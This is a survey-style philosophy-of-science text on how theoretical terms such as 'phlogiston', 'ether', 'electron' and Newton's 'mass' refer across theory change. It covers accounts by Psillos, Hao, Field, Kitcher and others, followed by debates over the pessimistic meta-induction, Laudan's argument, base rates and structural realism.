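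The same standard seems to count against 'heaviness'. Dropping things near the ground does not show whether their heaviness is inside them or depends on the earth, just as burning things did not show the phlogiston chemists which way the substance moved. If the description 'released from the fuel' makes 'phlogiston' fail to refer, 'internal to the body' should make 'heaviness' fail too. Rivat can reply that Galileo did not commit himself to the deeper nature of heaviness, so 'internal to the body' need not belong to the core description in any strong sense. But then the verdict depends on what the core includes, and Rivat says that his account takes the core description as given. His restriction usefully removes claims about untested conditions, but Stanford's difficulty remains for the other claims.

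### Electrons and the apparatus

Hao accepts most of Rivat's account but thinks that it leaves out cases where a term refers although the theory behind it is not accurate over any range. One such case is the gas that Priestley collected and described by its lack of phlogiston. Her alternative relies on what the experimenters knew how to do. The description that fixes a term's referent has two parts:

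- the causal properties that scientists attribute to the thing to explain what they observe
- the experimental set-up in which it appears to have those properties, including how to build the apparatus and the surrounding conditions.

A description of this kind, Hao argues, can be exactly true and can stay true when the theory changes. The cloud chamber is her main example. It is a container of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets. From such trails, early twentieth-century physicists inferred that an electron always has a definite position and momentum, which Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out:

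Δx Δp ≥ ℏ/2,

where Δx and Δp are the uncertainties in position and momentum, and ℏ is a very small constant.

But a cloud chamber is too coarse to show the difference. If a droplet locates an electron to within a tenth of a millimetre, the principle requires an uncertainty in momentum of at least about 5 × 10⁻³¹ kilogram-metres per second. For a fast electron from a radioactive source, that is roughly a billionth of its momentum. So 'has a definite position and momentum' is false of electrons in general, but Hao holds that it is true of them as they behave in a cloud chamber, at a level of description that leaves out negligible effects. The early physicists did not have to know about those effects to build a chamber that detects electrons, and chambers built to their instructions still do.

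By the same test, "phlogiston" does not refer. According to Hao, nothing in any experiment is a part of the fuel that causes burning by leaving it.

Whether the description holds can depend heavily on its wording, as the case of J. J. Thomson's "corpuscles" shows. Hao lists the properties that picked them out in 1897, including a mass-to-charge ratio about 1,400 times smaller than that of a hydrogen atom. The modern figure is about 1,836 for a hydrogen nucleus. Thomson's number is therefore not exactly true of electrons, and the difference is not a negligible quantum effect. To be true of electrons, the description would have to give a rougher value, or give the number only as the result that Thomson's apparatus produced.

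Choosing which experiments to include is also a problem. When hot charcoal turns a calx back into metal, electrons move as phlogiston was supposed to. If this experiment alone fixed the referent, 'phlogiston' would have an accurate causal description and would refer to electrons. Hao avoids this by including what the chemists said about burning. That is reasonable, since they used one word for both processes, but her account also has to specify how much to include.

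Too much detail about the set-up in the description does less harm than too much theory. If all the first cloud chambers were in the northern hemisphere, a cautious physicist might include their location in the description. 'Electron' would still refer to electrons in Australia, because for Hao the description only helps the physicist who introduces the term to single out the kind, and does not become part of the term's meaning. Later speakers inherit the referent, as on the causal theory, even if they have never heard of a cloud chamber.

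Nola worries that 'T has power P' would be knowable without evidence. Hao replies that if the power is not part of what 'T' means, understanding the term does not show that T has it. Two terms with different descriptions can also share a referent. Physicists used 'beta particles' for particles given off in one kind of radioactive decay, and only later found that these were electrons.

Hao applies a distinction from the philosopher Keith Donnellan to terms such as 'quark', which Murray Gell-Mann introduced in 1964 before any experiment could fix its referent. If someone at a party looks at a guest and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?", the question is about that guest even if his glass contains water. But if the speaker has only heard a report that a man is drinking a martini, and the report is false, the question is about nobody. Hao treats 'quark' in 1964 like the second case, so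 the word referred to something only if Gell-Mann's description was exactly true. Experiments at the end of the 1960s then gave physicists a causal description that could fix the referent. Hao's account is stricter than Lewis's, which would have let the word refer from the start to something that nearly fitted the description.

### Letting a later theory decide

On Psillos's account, Lavoisier's word 'oxygen' referred to nothing if his core description of oxygen included his mistaken belief that it makes acids acidic. Iikawa and Sasaki (2024), in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, avoid this result by taking the core description from a later theory, so that Lavoisier's word refers to whatever uniquely fits modern chemistry's core description of oxygen.

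A mixed account also requires a link between Lavoisier's word "oxygen" and the modern one. Lavoisier and modern chemists must share some descriptions, such as that certain experiments produce the gas, and the modern core description must explain why those shared descriptions hold. Modern chemistry does explain why heating the red calx of mercury gives off oxygen. Lavoisier's mistake about acids does not affect the link, because modern chemists do not share it.

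In some cases this makes past reference depend on later choices. Eighteenth-century chemists identified gold partly by its dissolving only in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Platinum has the same property. People who think later events help determine earlier meanings argue that if people had decided to count platinum as gold, earlier speakers' 'gold' would have covered both metals.

In a 2022 paper, Reinikainen objected that such views need to distinguish between what later speakers think an old word referred to and what it really referred to. Iikawa and Sasaki answer that later speakers can still be wrong, because their own core description may fit nothing or they may have misunderstood what earlier speakers believed. If Lavoisier's experiment had not produced oxygen, modern chemists would be wrong to rely on it as a link.

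Hao objects that Iikawa and Sasaki's account does not require a causal link between the term and the phenomena that the theory successfully explained. Realists believe in unobservable things because of those successes, so Hao wants the successes to help determine what the terms refer to. Iikawa and Sasaki also give up on meeting Stanford's challenge, at least in the form that Rivat tries to meet. They accept that reference is always provisional, because if future theories determine what present terms refer to, nobody can be sure now what those terms refer to.

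Iikawa and Sasaki's treatment of the ether depends on whose reinterpretation counts. According to Psillos, Einstein identified the referent of 'luminiferous ether' with the electromagnetic field, and Iikawa and Sasaki say that the old term refers to the field if this identification succeeds. But people usually conclude from Einstein's work that there is no ether. Phlogiston raises a similar question, because Priestley eventually identified it with inflammable air, now called hydrogen. If chemists had followed him and kept the word, their theory might have made earlier uses of 'phlogiston' refer to hydrogen. They dropped the word instead, so no later theory supplies a core description for it.

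On all four accounts, 'phlogiston' does not refer, but the accounts differ on 'ether'. In the table, 'inferred' marks a verdict that seems to follow from an account but is not stated in it.

| Account | Phlogiston | Ether | Electron, in early use | Gravity, in Newton's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psillos | Fails to refer | Refers to the electromagnetic field | Refers if a definite position is outside the core (inferred) | Fails to refer (inferred, following Rivat) |
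| Rivat | Fails to refer | Fails to refer | Refers within the range of the early experiments (inferred) | Refers to a relation between slow, distant bodies of low density |
| Hao | Fails to refer | Fails to refer if the description includes its mechanical nature (inferred) | Refers | Refers (inferred) |
| Iikawa and Sasaki | Fails to refer (inferred) | Refers to the electromagnetic field if Einstein's identification succeeds | Refers (inferred) | Refers to what later physics identifies as gravity (inferred) |

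## Terms that refer partly or indeterminately

Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that some terms neither refer to one thing nor refer to nothing. Descriptive, causal and mixed accounts usually assume that every term does one or the other. Field's example was Newton's word 'mass'. Einstein's physics has two quantities where Newton's has one, and Field thought that nothing in Newton's use of the word picks out one of them over the other.

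### Newton's 'mass'

A body's rest mass, also called its proper mass, is the mass that someone moving along with it would measure. It stays the same however fast the body goes. Relativistic mass increases with speed:

m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²),

where m₀ is the rest mass, v is the speed and c is the speed of light. If a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moves at 0.6c, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so its relativistic mass is 1.25 kg. At the speeds Newton knew about, the two quantities are almost equal. The earth moves around the sun at about 30 km per second, and at that speed they differ by about five parts in a billion.

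Newton defined mass as quantity of matter, which he measured by density and volume together. This definition doesn't help us choose between the candidates because, as the physicist Ernst Mach complained, density is just mass per unit of volume. We have to look instead at what else Newton and his followers said about mass. In the table, we test five of their claims on the 1 kg body moving at 0.6c.

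| Claim | If 'mass' is rest mass | If 'mass' is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body has the same mass at every speed. | True. It is always 1 kg. | False. It rises to 1.25 kg. |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | False. This gives 0.6 kg × c, and the right value is 0.75 kg × c. | True |
| A collision leaves the total mass unchanged. | False | True |
| Of two bodies with the same velocity, the one with more mass has more momentum. | True | True |
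| Force is mass times acceleration. | False | False |

For the third claim, suppose that two such bodies collide head on and stick together, and that no heat escapes. The resulting lump is at rest and has a rest mass of 2.5 kg, although each body had a rest mass of only 1 kg. Their relativistic masses already added up to 2.5 kg before the collision. The fifth claim fails because accelerating the body forward by one metre per second per second takes a force of about 1.95 newtons, and neither candidate gives that number. Newton stated the law in terms of change of momentum, and his version is true of relativistic mass.

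According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concludes that the Newtonians' 'mass' partially refers to both quantities. Under Field's rule, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible candidate, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. A candidate is admissible if the way people use the word does not rule it out. Electric charge, for instance, is not an admissible candidate for 'mass'.

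By this rule, if Newton said that the sun has more mass than the earth, he said something true, which he could not have done if 'mass' referred to nothing. His claims that a body has the same mass at every speed and that momentum is mass times velocity are each neither true nor false. But the conjunction of the two is false, because each candidate makes one of them false. So Newton's theory can be false even though neither of these claims is false on its own.

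Field gives an older example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, people did not distinguish a thing's mass from its weight, and they used 'heavier than' almost entirely for things at the earth's surface, where whatever has more mass also weighs more. Suppose a 10 kg rock is on the moon, where it weighs about 16 newtons, and a 5 kg rock is on the earth, where it weighs about 49 newtons. Field holds that there is no fact about which rock was heavier in the old sense. But a lead ball was certainly heavier than a wooden ball of the same size beside it, since it had both more mass and more weight.

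### Doubts about partial reference

In a 1978 paper reprinted in Balashov and Rosenberg's *Philosophy of Science* (2002), Philip Kitcher doubted that 'mass' needs Field's treatment. He cited John Earman and Arthur Fine's reply to Field and, like them, could find no convincing example in the history of science that required partial reference.

Newton arguably meant rest mass. Physicists today usually mean rest mass by 'mass', and momentum does equal rest mass times velocity if velocity is measured using a clock carried by the body. At 0.6c, that clock runs slow by a factor of 0.8, so the body covers 0.75 light-seconds in each second of its own time, and 1 kg times 0.75c gives the right momentum. Newton thought that all good clocks agree, so he had no reason to say which clock to use. But measuring velocity this way moves some of the indeterminacy from 'mass' to 'velocity', and it does not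 help with the collision, where the total rest mass still changes. Rest mass is a somewhat better candidate than Field allowed, but not clearly the best one.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson has defended a more general argument against indeterminacy. Either Newton's 'mass' referred to rest mass or it did not, and either way there must be a fact about what the word referred to, even if nobody can discover it. Field finds this "beyond belief". He accepts that some facts are beyond our reach, such as details of the inside of a black hole, but he doesn't think there is a hidden fact of this kind about Newton's word. He points out that physicists also distinguish questions nobody can answer from questions with no answer. Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact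 to discover.

Steve Leeds accepts that old terms can be indeterminate but denies that our own can, because it seems trivially true that our word 'mass' refers to mass and to nothing else. Field answers that 'refers' can be indeterminate too. If we interpret 'mass' as rest mass, we must also interpret 'refers' as pairing the word with rest mass, and the same goes for any other candidate. "'Mass' refers to mass" is then true on every interpretation, but this does not show that 'mass' has only one candidate. Field also thinks that some present terms are suspect. Physicists expect that the fields in Einstein's theory of gravity make no sense at very small distances, but they keep using terms for them because they have no replacements yet.

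### Kitcher on 'dephlogisticated air'

Kitcher proposes that different uses of one term can refer to different things. He imagines a millionaire, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires a double to lead her public life. The double moves to a new town and makes friends. When one friend promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen, he refers to the millionaire, and he can't keep his promise. When another friend, George, tells Alice that Eustacia has invited them skiing, he refers to the double.

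On Kitcher's account, each use of a term goes back to an initiating event, in which someone singled a thing out by description or had causal contact with it. A term's reference potential is the set of events that can initiate its use in a community. The set for 'dephlogisticated air' included describing the gas as air without phlogiston and making it from the red calx of mercury.

When Priestley first concluded that his new gas was dephlogisticated air, the description fixed what his words referred to, so they referred to nothing. When he later breathed the gas and wrote that his "breast felt peculiarly light and easy for some time afterwards", he was referring to oxygen. So was Cavendish when he reported that exploding dephlogisticated air with inflammable air produced water. Kitcher finds that even 'phlogiston' refers in some uses. After Priestley identified phlogiston with inflammable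 air, he used the word in some letters to record that gas's properties, so he was referring to hydrogen.

Field's rule would not count a report such as 'Mice live longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air' as true if the candidates for 'dephlogisticated air' were oxygen and nothing, because the report would not be true on both. Kitcher can say that Priestley's report was simply true. Hao agrees that Priestley referred to the oxygen in his jar, on the grounds that Priestley's method still produces oxygen.

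Sankey objected that Priestley meant to speak of one substance throughout. Kitcher can accept this, since Priestley and his allies believed that both uses picked out the same gas. If one of them misidentified what another was referring to, the speaker would have made the same mistake. Lavoisier did not share their belief but knew they held it, so he could work out what they were talking about in each case. In *Genes* (1982), Kitcher grants that a later theory may have no term with the same reference potential, and says that if Kuhn and Feyerabend mean only this by 'incommensurability', they are right.

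The account also explains how a concept can change completely without a sudden break. Chemists add a new way of fixing a term's referent when they think it picks out the same thing as the old ways, and drop an old way when they find it does not. Eventually none of the original ways may be left.

Alasti argues in *Speaker's Reference, Theoretical Terms and Continuity of Paradigms* that a causal theorist can explain Kitcher's examples without letting a term's own referent vary. A speaker can mean something that the words do not fit, as when a partygoer asks about 'the man drinking a martini' and the man's glass holds water. Kripke called the thing the speaker means the speaker's referent, and the thing the words pick out the semantic referent. On Alasti's reading, 'dephlogisticated air' has no semantic referent if a description determines what it refers to, but Priestley sometimes used the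 term to mean oxygen.

Alasti notes that if Priestley had instead given the gas in his jar an arbitrary name, that name would have referred semantically to oxygen. So, oddly, whether chemists before and after Lavoisier were talking about the same thing would depend on a choice of label that made no difference to Priestley's theory. This counts in favour of Kitcher's approach, on which it doesn't matter whether 'dephlogisticated air' is a name or a description. Alasti also notes that if 'phlogiston' itself referred to oxygen, 'air purified of phlogiston' would refer to nitrogen, which is most of what remains when oxygen is removed from air, and which puts candles out.

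### Assigning referents without hindsight

Kitcher decides what a use of a term refers to by asking which hypothesis best explains why the speaker said it. Following Richard Grandy, he adds a 'principle of humanity', by which we assume that the speaker's beliefs and desires are connected with each other and with the world much as ours are. A historian who applies this to Priestley already knows about oxygen, which raises the question of whether anyone could have applied it in 1776.

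A chemist of that year could have seen that Priestley sometimes reasoned from a description and sometimes reported on samples. Kitcher argues that such differences exist even when both ways of referring lead to the same thing. Cavendish made hydrogen, which he called "inflammable air", by pouring acid on metal and also by passing steam over hot iron. Kitcher imagines a world where the steam comes from a liquid that only resembles water, and passing it over the iron produces a different gas. In that world, "inflammable air" would refer to hydrogen in some of Cavendish's reports and to the other gas in others. Since Cavendish uses the term the same way in both worlds, he must have had two ways of referring in ours too.

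The chemist of 1776 could therefore have said that if the gas from the red calx is not air without phlogiston, then Priestley's reports about mice are about the gas and some of his theoretical remarks are about nothing. Only later chemistry could show that the gas is not air without phlogiston. Having to wait for later chemistry is not a fault in Kitcher's method, because what a word refers to depends on what exists.

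But hindsight could also affect which initiating event a historian chooses. Priestley had two reasons to say that dephlogisticated air supports burning better than common air. He had watched a candle burn in it, and his theory implied that air without phlogiston can absorb more of it. If he was relying on the theory, his words may have referred to nothing. A historian who knows that the jar held oxygen will be tempted to choose the reading that makes Priestley right. The principle of humanity requires only the reading that best explains what he said, and both readings explain it well. Kitcher accepts that sometimes we may only be able to list the candidates. He thought that Field's method might complement his own, and it could help in cases like this one.

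Hindsight matters most where people have no sample of the thing they are naming. According to Kitcher, early geneticists who spoke of genes or 'factors' referred to segments of chromosomes, even if they denied that these were parts of chromosomes, because those segments produced the effects they traced in their breeding experiments. But oxygen produced many of the effects that Stahl studied, and Kitcher doesn't want Stahl's 'phlogiston' to refer to oxygen, so he needs to say that Stahl intended his description to fix the referent.

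Kitcher distinguishes two intentions a scientist may have. Some scientists intend to name a natural kind, and will give up their description if it turns out not to fit one. Others intend to name whatever fits the description, and will keep the description even if it picks out no natural kind. The difference is clear enough when the scientist has thought about it. But Stahl was confident that phlogiston was both a real kind and something that burning things release, so he may never have formed either intention.

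### When usage leaves the choice open

Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, argue that this sort of indecision is normal. Their main topic is consciousness, but the argument applies to concepts in general:

1. Because of the qua problem, a concept must contain enough information to single out a referent.
2. It must not contain everything people believe about the referent, since some of those beliefs will be false and nothing would fit.
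3. Between these limits, including a further belief makes no difference to what the concept refers to, as long as the belief is true of the referent.
4. So people who are sure of a belief have no reason to settle whether the concept includes it.
5. If the belief then proves false, their past usage leaves both revision and elimination open.

Papineau's earlier example of atoms and their nuclei illustrates the third step. Brown and Papineau say that if the particles we call atoms had turned out to have no nuclei, it would have been open whether they were atoms. The concept is indeterminate in our world too, but this causes no problem because the particles do have nuclei.

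People who used the terms 'star' and 'caloric' did lose a belief they had been sure of. Early astronomers thought that the stars were fixed in spheres that turned around the earth. Their successors gave up the spheres and revised their beliefs about stars. Nineteenth-century physicists gave up the idea that heat is a fluid and concluded that there was no caloric. Brown and Papineau think that the astronomers could instead have said that there are no stars, only distant sources of light, and that the physicists could have said that caloric is the energy of moving particles.

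On this view, people who disagree about whether such a term refers may disagree only about words. Brown and Papineau apply this to free will. Suppose everyone accepts that physical laws govern all human decisions. Some will say that nobody has free will, and others that free will is just the ability to decide without coercion. Brown and Papineau regard this as a choice about how to use a term. They think whether we should still blame and punish people is a serious question, but we can ask it without using the words 'free will'.

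The indeterminacy here differs in kind from Field's. Newton's 'mass' has two real quantities as candidates, and many sentences are true of both. 'Caloric' has only one candidate, and the question is whether it comes close enough to count, as Lewis's near-realisers do. Because of this difference, applying Field's rule to 'star' gives a result that is very hard to believe. A medieval sailor who said 'There are stars out tonight' would have spoken truly if 'star' did not require a sphere, and falsely if it did, so Field's rule makes his statement neither true nor false.

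### Whether the choice was really free

Scientists' decisions look more principled than Brown and Papineau suggest. Sailors could point to the stars and steer by them without any opinion about celestial spheres, so most of what they said about stars still held after the spheres were abandoned. Nobody could point to caloric in the same way, because physicists had introduced it as a fluid whose flow explained heating and cooling, and without the fluid they lost the explanation. If usage had left both choices open, we might also expect some astronomers to have said that there were no stars.

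Brown and Papineau consider a similar objection about witches. If the people who put women on trial at Salem had become convinced that the women had no supernatural powers, they would surely have stopped calling them witches. Brown and Papineau reply that a community can have strong practical reasons to drop a word, or to keep it, even when its old meaning allows either choice. At Salem, the reason to drop the word would have been that it could get harmless neighbours hanged. The same reply can be made about stars, since astronomers had good reason to keep a word that everyone needed. So a decision about how to use a word can be reasonable, and even unanimous, without being correct about what the word already meant.

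This reply works only if we can separate practical reasons from meaning. Papineau's earlier test was to ask people what they would say if a belief proved false. If everyone at Salem would have answered that a woman without powers is no witch, that seems to be evidence that powers were part of the meaning of 'witch' before anyone had to choose. Brown and Papineau could say that such answers only predict what people would decide, but then it is hard to say what would show that any belief is part of a word's meaning, and their argument assumes that some are. Their case is strongest where people would have hesitated or disagreed about what to say, and much weaker for 'witch' and 'star', where the answer seems to have been obvious.

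## Successful theories whose terms fail to refer

Physicists and chemists used caloric to explain how heat spreads through bodies and what part it plays in chemical reactions, and many of their explanations worked. If 'caloric' refers to nothing, this success is awkward for scientific realists. They hold that the theories of a well-developed science are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe, and that the central terms of those theories refer.

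Realists argue mainly from the success of scientific theories. Engineers design transistors by treating electric current as the motion of electrons, and the transistors behave as expected. If nothing like electrons existed, that would be an astonishing coincidence. Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and philosophers call this the no-miracles argument. It is an inference to the best explanation, on which the theories are probably roughly true because that would best explain their success. Instrumentalists reject the inference. They treat a theory as a tool for predicting observations and see no need to believe in the unobservable things it describes.

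### Two arguments from discarded theories

In 1978 Putnam described a threat to his own position, the pessimistic meta-induction. It is an induction about theories rather than about the things that theories describe, hence 'meta'. Cummiskey sets it out in four steps, following Michael Devitt:

1. According to present science, most of the unobservable things in any past theory do not exist.
2. So, according to some future science, most of the unobservable things in present theories probably do not exist either.
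3. Scientific realists hold that most of the things in present theories do exist.
4. So scientific realism is probably false.

Putnam wanted an account of reference that would block this argument, which is why he gave Bohr's early 'electron' the benefit of the doubt.

A long list of discarded theories would not by itself support the prediction in step 2. *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi 2005) takes this point from Marc Lange and illustrates it with a company board of ten members that has changed 240 times in ten years. Nine members may have stayed throughout while the tenth seat kept changing hands, so the number of changes doesn't show that most of the board will be gone within a year. Most discarded theories could likewise come from a few unsettled subjects.

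Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, gave an argument that does not depend on any prediction about future science:

1. A theory is approximately true only if its central terms refer.
2. Many past theories were successful although their central terms, by present lights, do not refer.
3. So many successful theories were not even approximately true.
4. So a theory's success is not a good reason to think that it is approximately true.

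Laudan supported the first premise with examples. One was that if there were nothing like genes, no theory of genes could be close to the truth, however well it had done in tests. He called a theory successful if it explained a wide range of things and made predictions that came true. He kept this standard loose because a very strict one would leave realists little scientific success to explain.

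Laudan supported the second premise with a list of twelve theories. Four were the theories of the luminiferous ether, the electromagnetic ether, phlogiston and caloric. The theories of crystal spheres and circular inertia, a supposed natural tendency to keep moving in a circle, came from astronomy and mechanics. Those of the four bodily humours, vital forces and spontaneous generation came from medicine and biology. The other three were the theory that static electricity is a flow of fine matter, the geology that relied on Noah's flood, and the theory that heat is vibration. Laudan thought that for every successful theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose terms do not, but he did not count them.

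Some of the twelve theories are doubtful examples of failed reference. One version of the vibratory theory held that heat is the vibration of a body's particles, which is close to what physicists now believe about heat in solids. Only some of the humoral theory's terms fail to refer, since one of the four humours was blood.

Laudan can argue from the claim that there is no ether even though he doubts that success is evidence of truth. As Saatsi explains, he only has to borrow the realist's assumption that it is. If success is a reliable sign of truth, then present theories, which are successful, are mostly true, and the many past theories that conflict with them are false. But many of those past theories were successful too, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. The argument would work even if scientists never replaced another theory.

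Laudan also argued that reference does not guarantee success. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move fared badly for some thirty years before geologists accepted a much-modified version. In the eighteenth century, most chemists gave up on explaining reactions by atoms because the attempt had achieved so little. Yet atoms exist, and the continents do move. Laudan concluded that a theory's success needs some explanation besides the fact that its terms refer.

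### Letting the old terms refer

Hardin and Rosenberg's *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) offers realists two alternative replies. The first is that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer. Their example was Gregor Mendel's theory of heredity. They thought that nothing in nature is like the gene as Mendel or his immediate successors understood it, but that his laws of inheritance were close to the truth.

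Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, objected that this reply gives up the inference realists depend on. Hardin and Rosenberg used modern genetics to judge that Mendel's genes did not exist. But realists believe in modern genes because modern genetics is successful. If the success of Mendel's theory did not show that his genes existed, it is hard to see why the success of modern genetics should show that modern genes do.

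Mendel's 'gene' is also a disputed example of reference failure. Putnam counted it as a referring term, and Kitcher held that early geneticists were referring to segments of chromosomes. On their view, the case does not show that a theory can be approximately true even if its terms fail to refer.

The second reply is to let reference follow causal role, so that 'ether' referred to the electromagnetic field. Laudan objected that this makes reference trivial. Aristotle explained the fall of heavy bodies by their natural place, Descartes by whirlpools of matter, and Newton by gravitational attraction. If sharing a causal role is enough, all three were referring to the same thing, "the cause of fall". Laudan thought they gave different answers to the same problem, and that what a theory refers to should depend on its answer.

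Hardin and Rosenberg could require more than a shared effect for a term to refer. The electromagnetic field carries the energy of light at a finite speed, as the ether was supposed to do, whereas Aristotle's natural place does not pull on a stone. But the more of the old description they require, the harder it becomes for old terms to refer, and they would need something like Psillos's core description to decide how much to require.

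Laudan's other objection is harder to meet. Even if 'ether' referred to the electromagnetic field, the physicists who used the term were wrong that light travels in a material medium, and yet their theory was highly successful. So its success was poor evidence for their beliefs about what carries light. Realists want to infer from a theory's success that the world is roughly as the theory describes it, and finding a referent for 'ether' does not restore that inference.

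### Which successes count

A realist can concede that some terms of a successful theory fail to refer and claim only that others do. Laudan answered that realists usually take evidence for a theory to support all of it, including its deepest claims about unobservable things. If tests support only some parts, the deepest claims may be among those with no support. Saatsi is more optimistic. He thinks careful case studies can identify which parts of a past theory produced its success and show that later theories kept them.

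Other realists restrict their argument to mature sciences. Laudan pointed out that they often define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones as special cases, which makes it true by definition that mature sciences preserve their theories. The restriction also does not exclude his best examples, since nineteenth-century physics relied on the ether and was mature by any reasonable standard.

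A stricter proposal is to count only novel predictions, meaning predictions of phenomena the theory was not designed to fit. This is sensible, because anyone can adjust a theory to fit facts already known. It removes much of Laudan's list, including the humours and probably the crystal spheres, but not the ether. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light for a prize in Paris. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, calculated that on this theory the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Poisson thought the result absurd, but another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and saw the spot.

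The phlogiston theory made at least one novel prediction too. In the early 1780s Priestley, who by then identified phlogiston with inflammable air (hydrogen), expected this gas to turn a calx back into metal without charcoal. He heated the calx of lead in the gas with a burning lens. Lead formed, and the gas disappeared as if the calx had absorbed it. In modern terms, the hydrogen took oxygen from the calx and formed water, which Priestley overlooked.

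Realists can reply that Fresnel's calculation adds up waves without using any fact about what the waves travel in, so the bright spot was never evidence for the ether. This reply is fair, but it relies on the claim that success supports only some parts of a theory, as well as on the appeal to novel predictions. Priestley's prediction is harder for realists to answer, because he derived it from the belief that a metal is a calx combined with phlogiston.

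Cummiskey restricts the realist's claim in another way, by distinguishing two kinds of success. A theory has phenomenal success when it accounts well for what people observe. It has what Cummiskey calls articulation when scientists keep discovering more about the nature of the thing behind the observations. Physicists first understood caloric by comparing the way a body holds it to the way a sponge holds water. The comparison helped them explain melting, boiling and the expansion of heated bodies, but it never led to a deeper understanding of what caloric was. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules did lead to a deeper understanding of what heat is.

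On this view, only articulation gives strong evidence that a term refers. Phenomenal success shows that scientists have something right, but does not show what it is. Cummiskey therefore expects that terms will sometimes fail to refer even as science progresses. For example, the caloric theorists' heat experiments remained good evidence for their successors, who could explain the same results by molecular motion. The meta-induction threatens realism only if the central terms of well-articulated theories have usually failed to refer, and Cummiskey doubts that they have.

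The ether is a difficult case for this view. Cummiskey says that physicists never gave a coherent account of it, but Laudan notes that they made detailed claims about its density, its fine structure and how far it could be compressed, and that Maxwell thought it better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. This must have looked much like articulation at the time. If articulation means discovering true things about the referent, physicists in Maxwell's day could not have known whether they had achieved it.

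### Base rates

An accurate test for a rare disease may give more false positives than true positives, because far more healthy people than sick people take it. In *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, Peter Lewis (2001) argues that Putnam and Laudan overlooked this. (He is not the David Lewis who defined theoretical terms.) He treats a theory's success as a test of its truth, but the argument works the same way if success is a test of whether the theory's terms refer.

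Suppose that 90% of theories whose central terms refer are successful, but only 10% of theories whose central terms don't refer are successful. Suppose also that the central terms refer in 100 of 1,000 past theories and in 900 of 1,000 present ones.

| Theories | Number | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, terms refer | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Past, terms do not refer | 900 | 90 | 810 |
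| Present, terms refer | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| Present, terms do not refer | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Half of the successful past theories do not refer, so a historian could easily compile a list like Laudan's, but almost 99% of the successful present theories refer. Success is an equally good test of reference in both periods, and only the proportion of all theories that refer has changed. Even Laudan's ratio of six successful theories that don't refer to every one that does would fit these error rates if about 18 in every 1,000 past theories referred.

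A list of successful but false theories does not show that success is a bad test of truth. To show that, critics would have to take a random sample of theories known to be false and find that a significant proportion were successful. Laudan chose his examples because they were successful, so his list can't be used to estimate that proportion.

The example assumes that most present theories refer, which the meta-induction denies. Peter Lewis offers a way to argue for this assumption. If 90% of theories that refer and 10% of those that don't are successful, and 820 out of 1,000 present theories are successful, then 900 of them refer. But this requires that most present theories are successful, while only 180 out of 1,000 past theories were. Saatsi finds it incredible that so many present theories are successful. He suggests glancing through the *Journal of Mathematical Physics* and asking how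 many of its theories are successful by a realist's strict standard.

The 10% figure is no more secure. Saatsi objects that nobody can say which non-referring theories to count. If historians include every idea anyone ever proposed, they may find 900 past theories that do not refer, 90 of them successful. If they include only the proposals that experts took seriously, they may find just 180, and the same 90 successes would make the rate 50%. Laudan's examples also cast doubt on the 90% figure, because atomic theories were unsuccessful for most of two thousand years even though atoms exist.

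Saatsi's deeper objection is that the no-miracles argument should apply at all times. In the example, 900 past theories do not refer, and a successful past theory has an even chance of being one of the few among them that succeeded by luck. An antirealist such as Bas van Fraassen can explain success in much the same way, by saying that scientists try many theories and discard those that fail, so it is no miracle that the survivors work. A realist who accepts this explanation for past successes needs a reason to reject it for present ones.

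### Structure without reference

Worrall, in *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*, describes Laudan as trying to turn the realists' argument from success on its head. In 1989 Worrall had proposed a compromise called structural realism. On this view, a successful theory can be right about how things are related even if it is wrong about what those things are. His main example was a set of equations that Fresnel derived for light striking glass. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane of the incoming and reflected rays, one of them is, apart from its sign,

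reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = sin(i − r)/sin(i + r).

Here i is the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the glass, r is the corresponding angle for the ray inside the glass, and the amplitude is the size of the vibration. If i is 45°, r is about 28° in ordinary glass, and the reflected amplitude is about 0.30 times the incoming amplitude.

Fresnel thought the amplitudes of light waves measured how far parts of the ether moved. In the modern theory, they measure the strength of an electric field. The equation is the same in both theories, so structural realists can explain Fresnel's success by the equation he got right, without finding a referent for 'ether'.

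Laudan had already rejected the kind of defence structural realists offer in 1981. He wrote that "closet positivists" might be content when a new theory keeps the mathematics of an old one, but that a genuine realist must insist that it also keep the old theory's ontology. This fairly describes the realists he was criticising, but it shows only that structural realism claims less than they did, not that it is false.

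Structural realism may also claim too little. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that, for any structure you choose, if there are enough things, some set of relations among them will have that structure. Knowing only that the world has a certain structure would then tell us little more than how many things it contains. Structural realists therefore have to specify which relations they mean, such as causal relations or those that laws of nature describe.

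Ladyman credits the phlogiston theory with getting part of the world's structure right, by which he means causal or lawlike relations. Its followers grouped burning with the roasting of metals. They also held that whatever restores a metal from its calx must give up phlogiston, as it would in burning. Modern chemists say instead that it must take up oxygen, but they agree that it undergoes the same change as in burning. This is why Priestley could predict that a gas that burns would restore lead from its calx.

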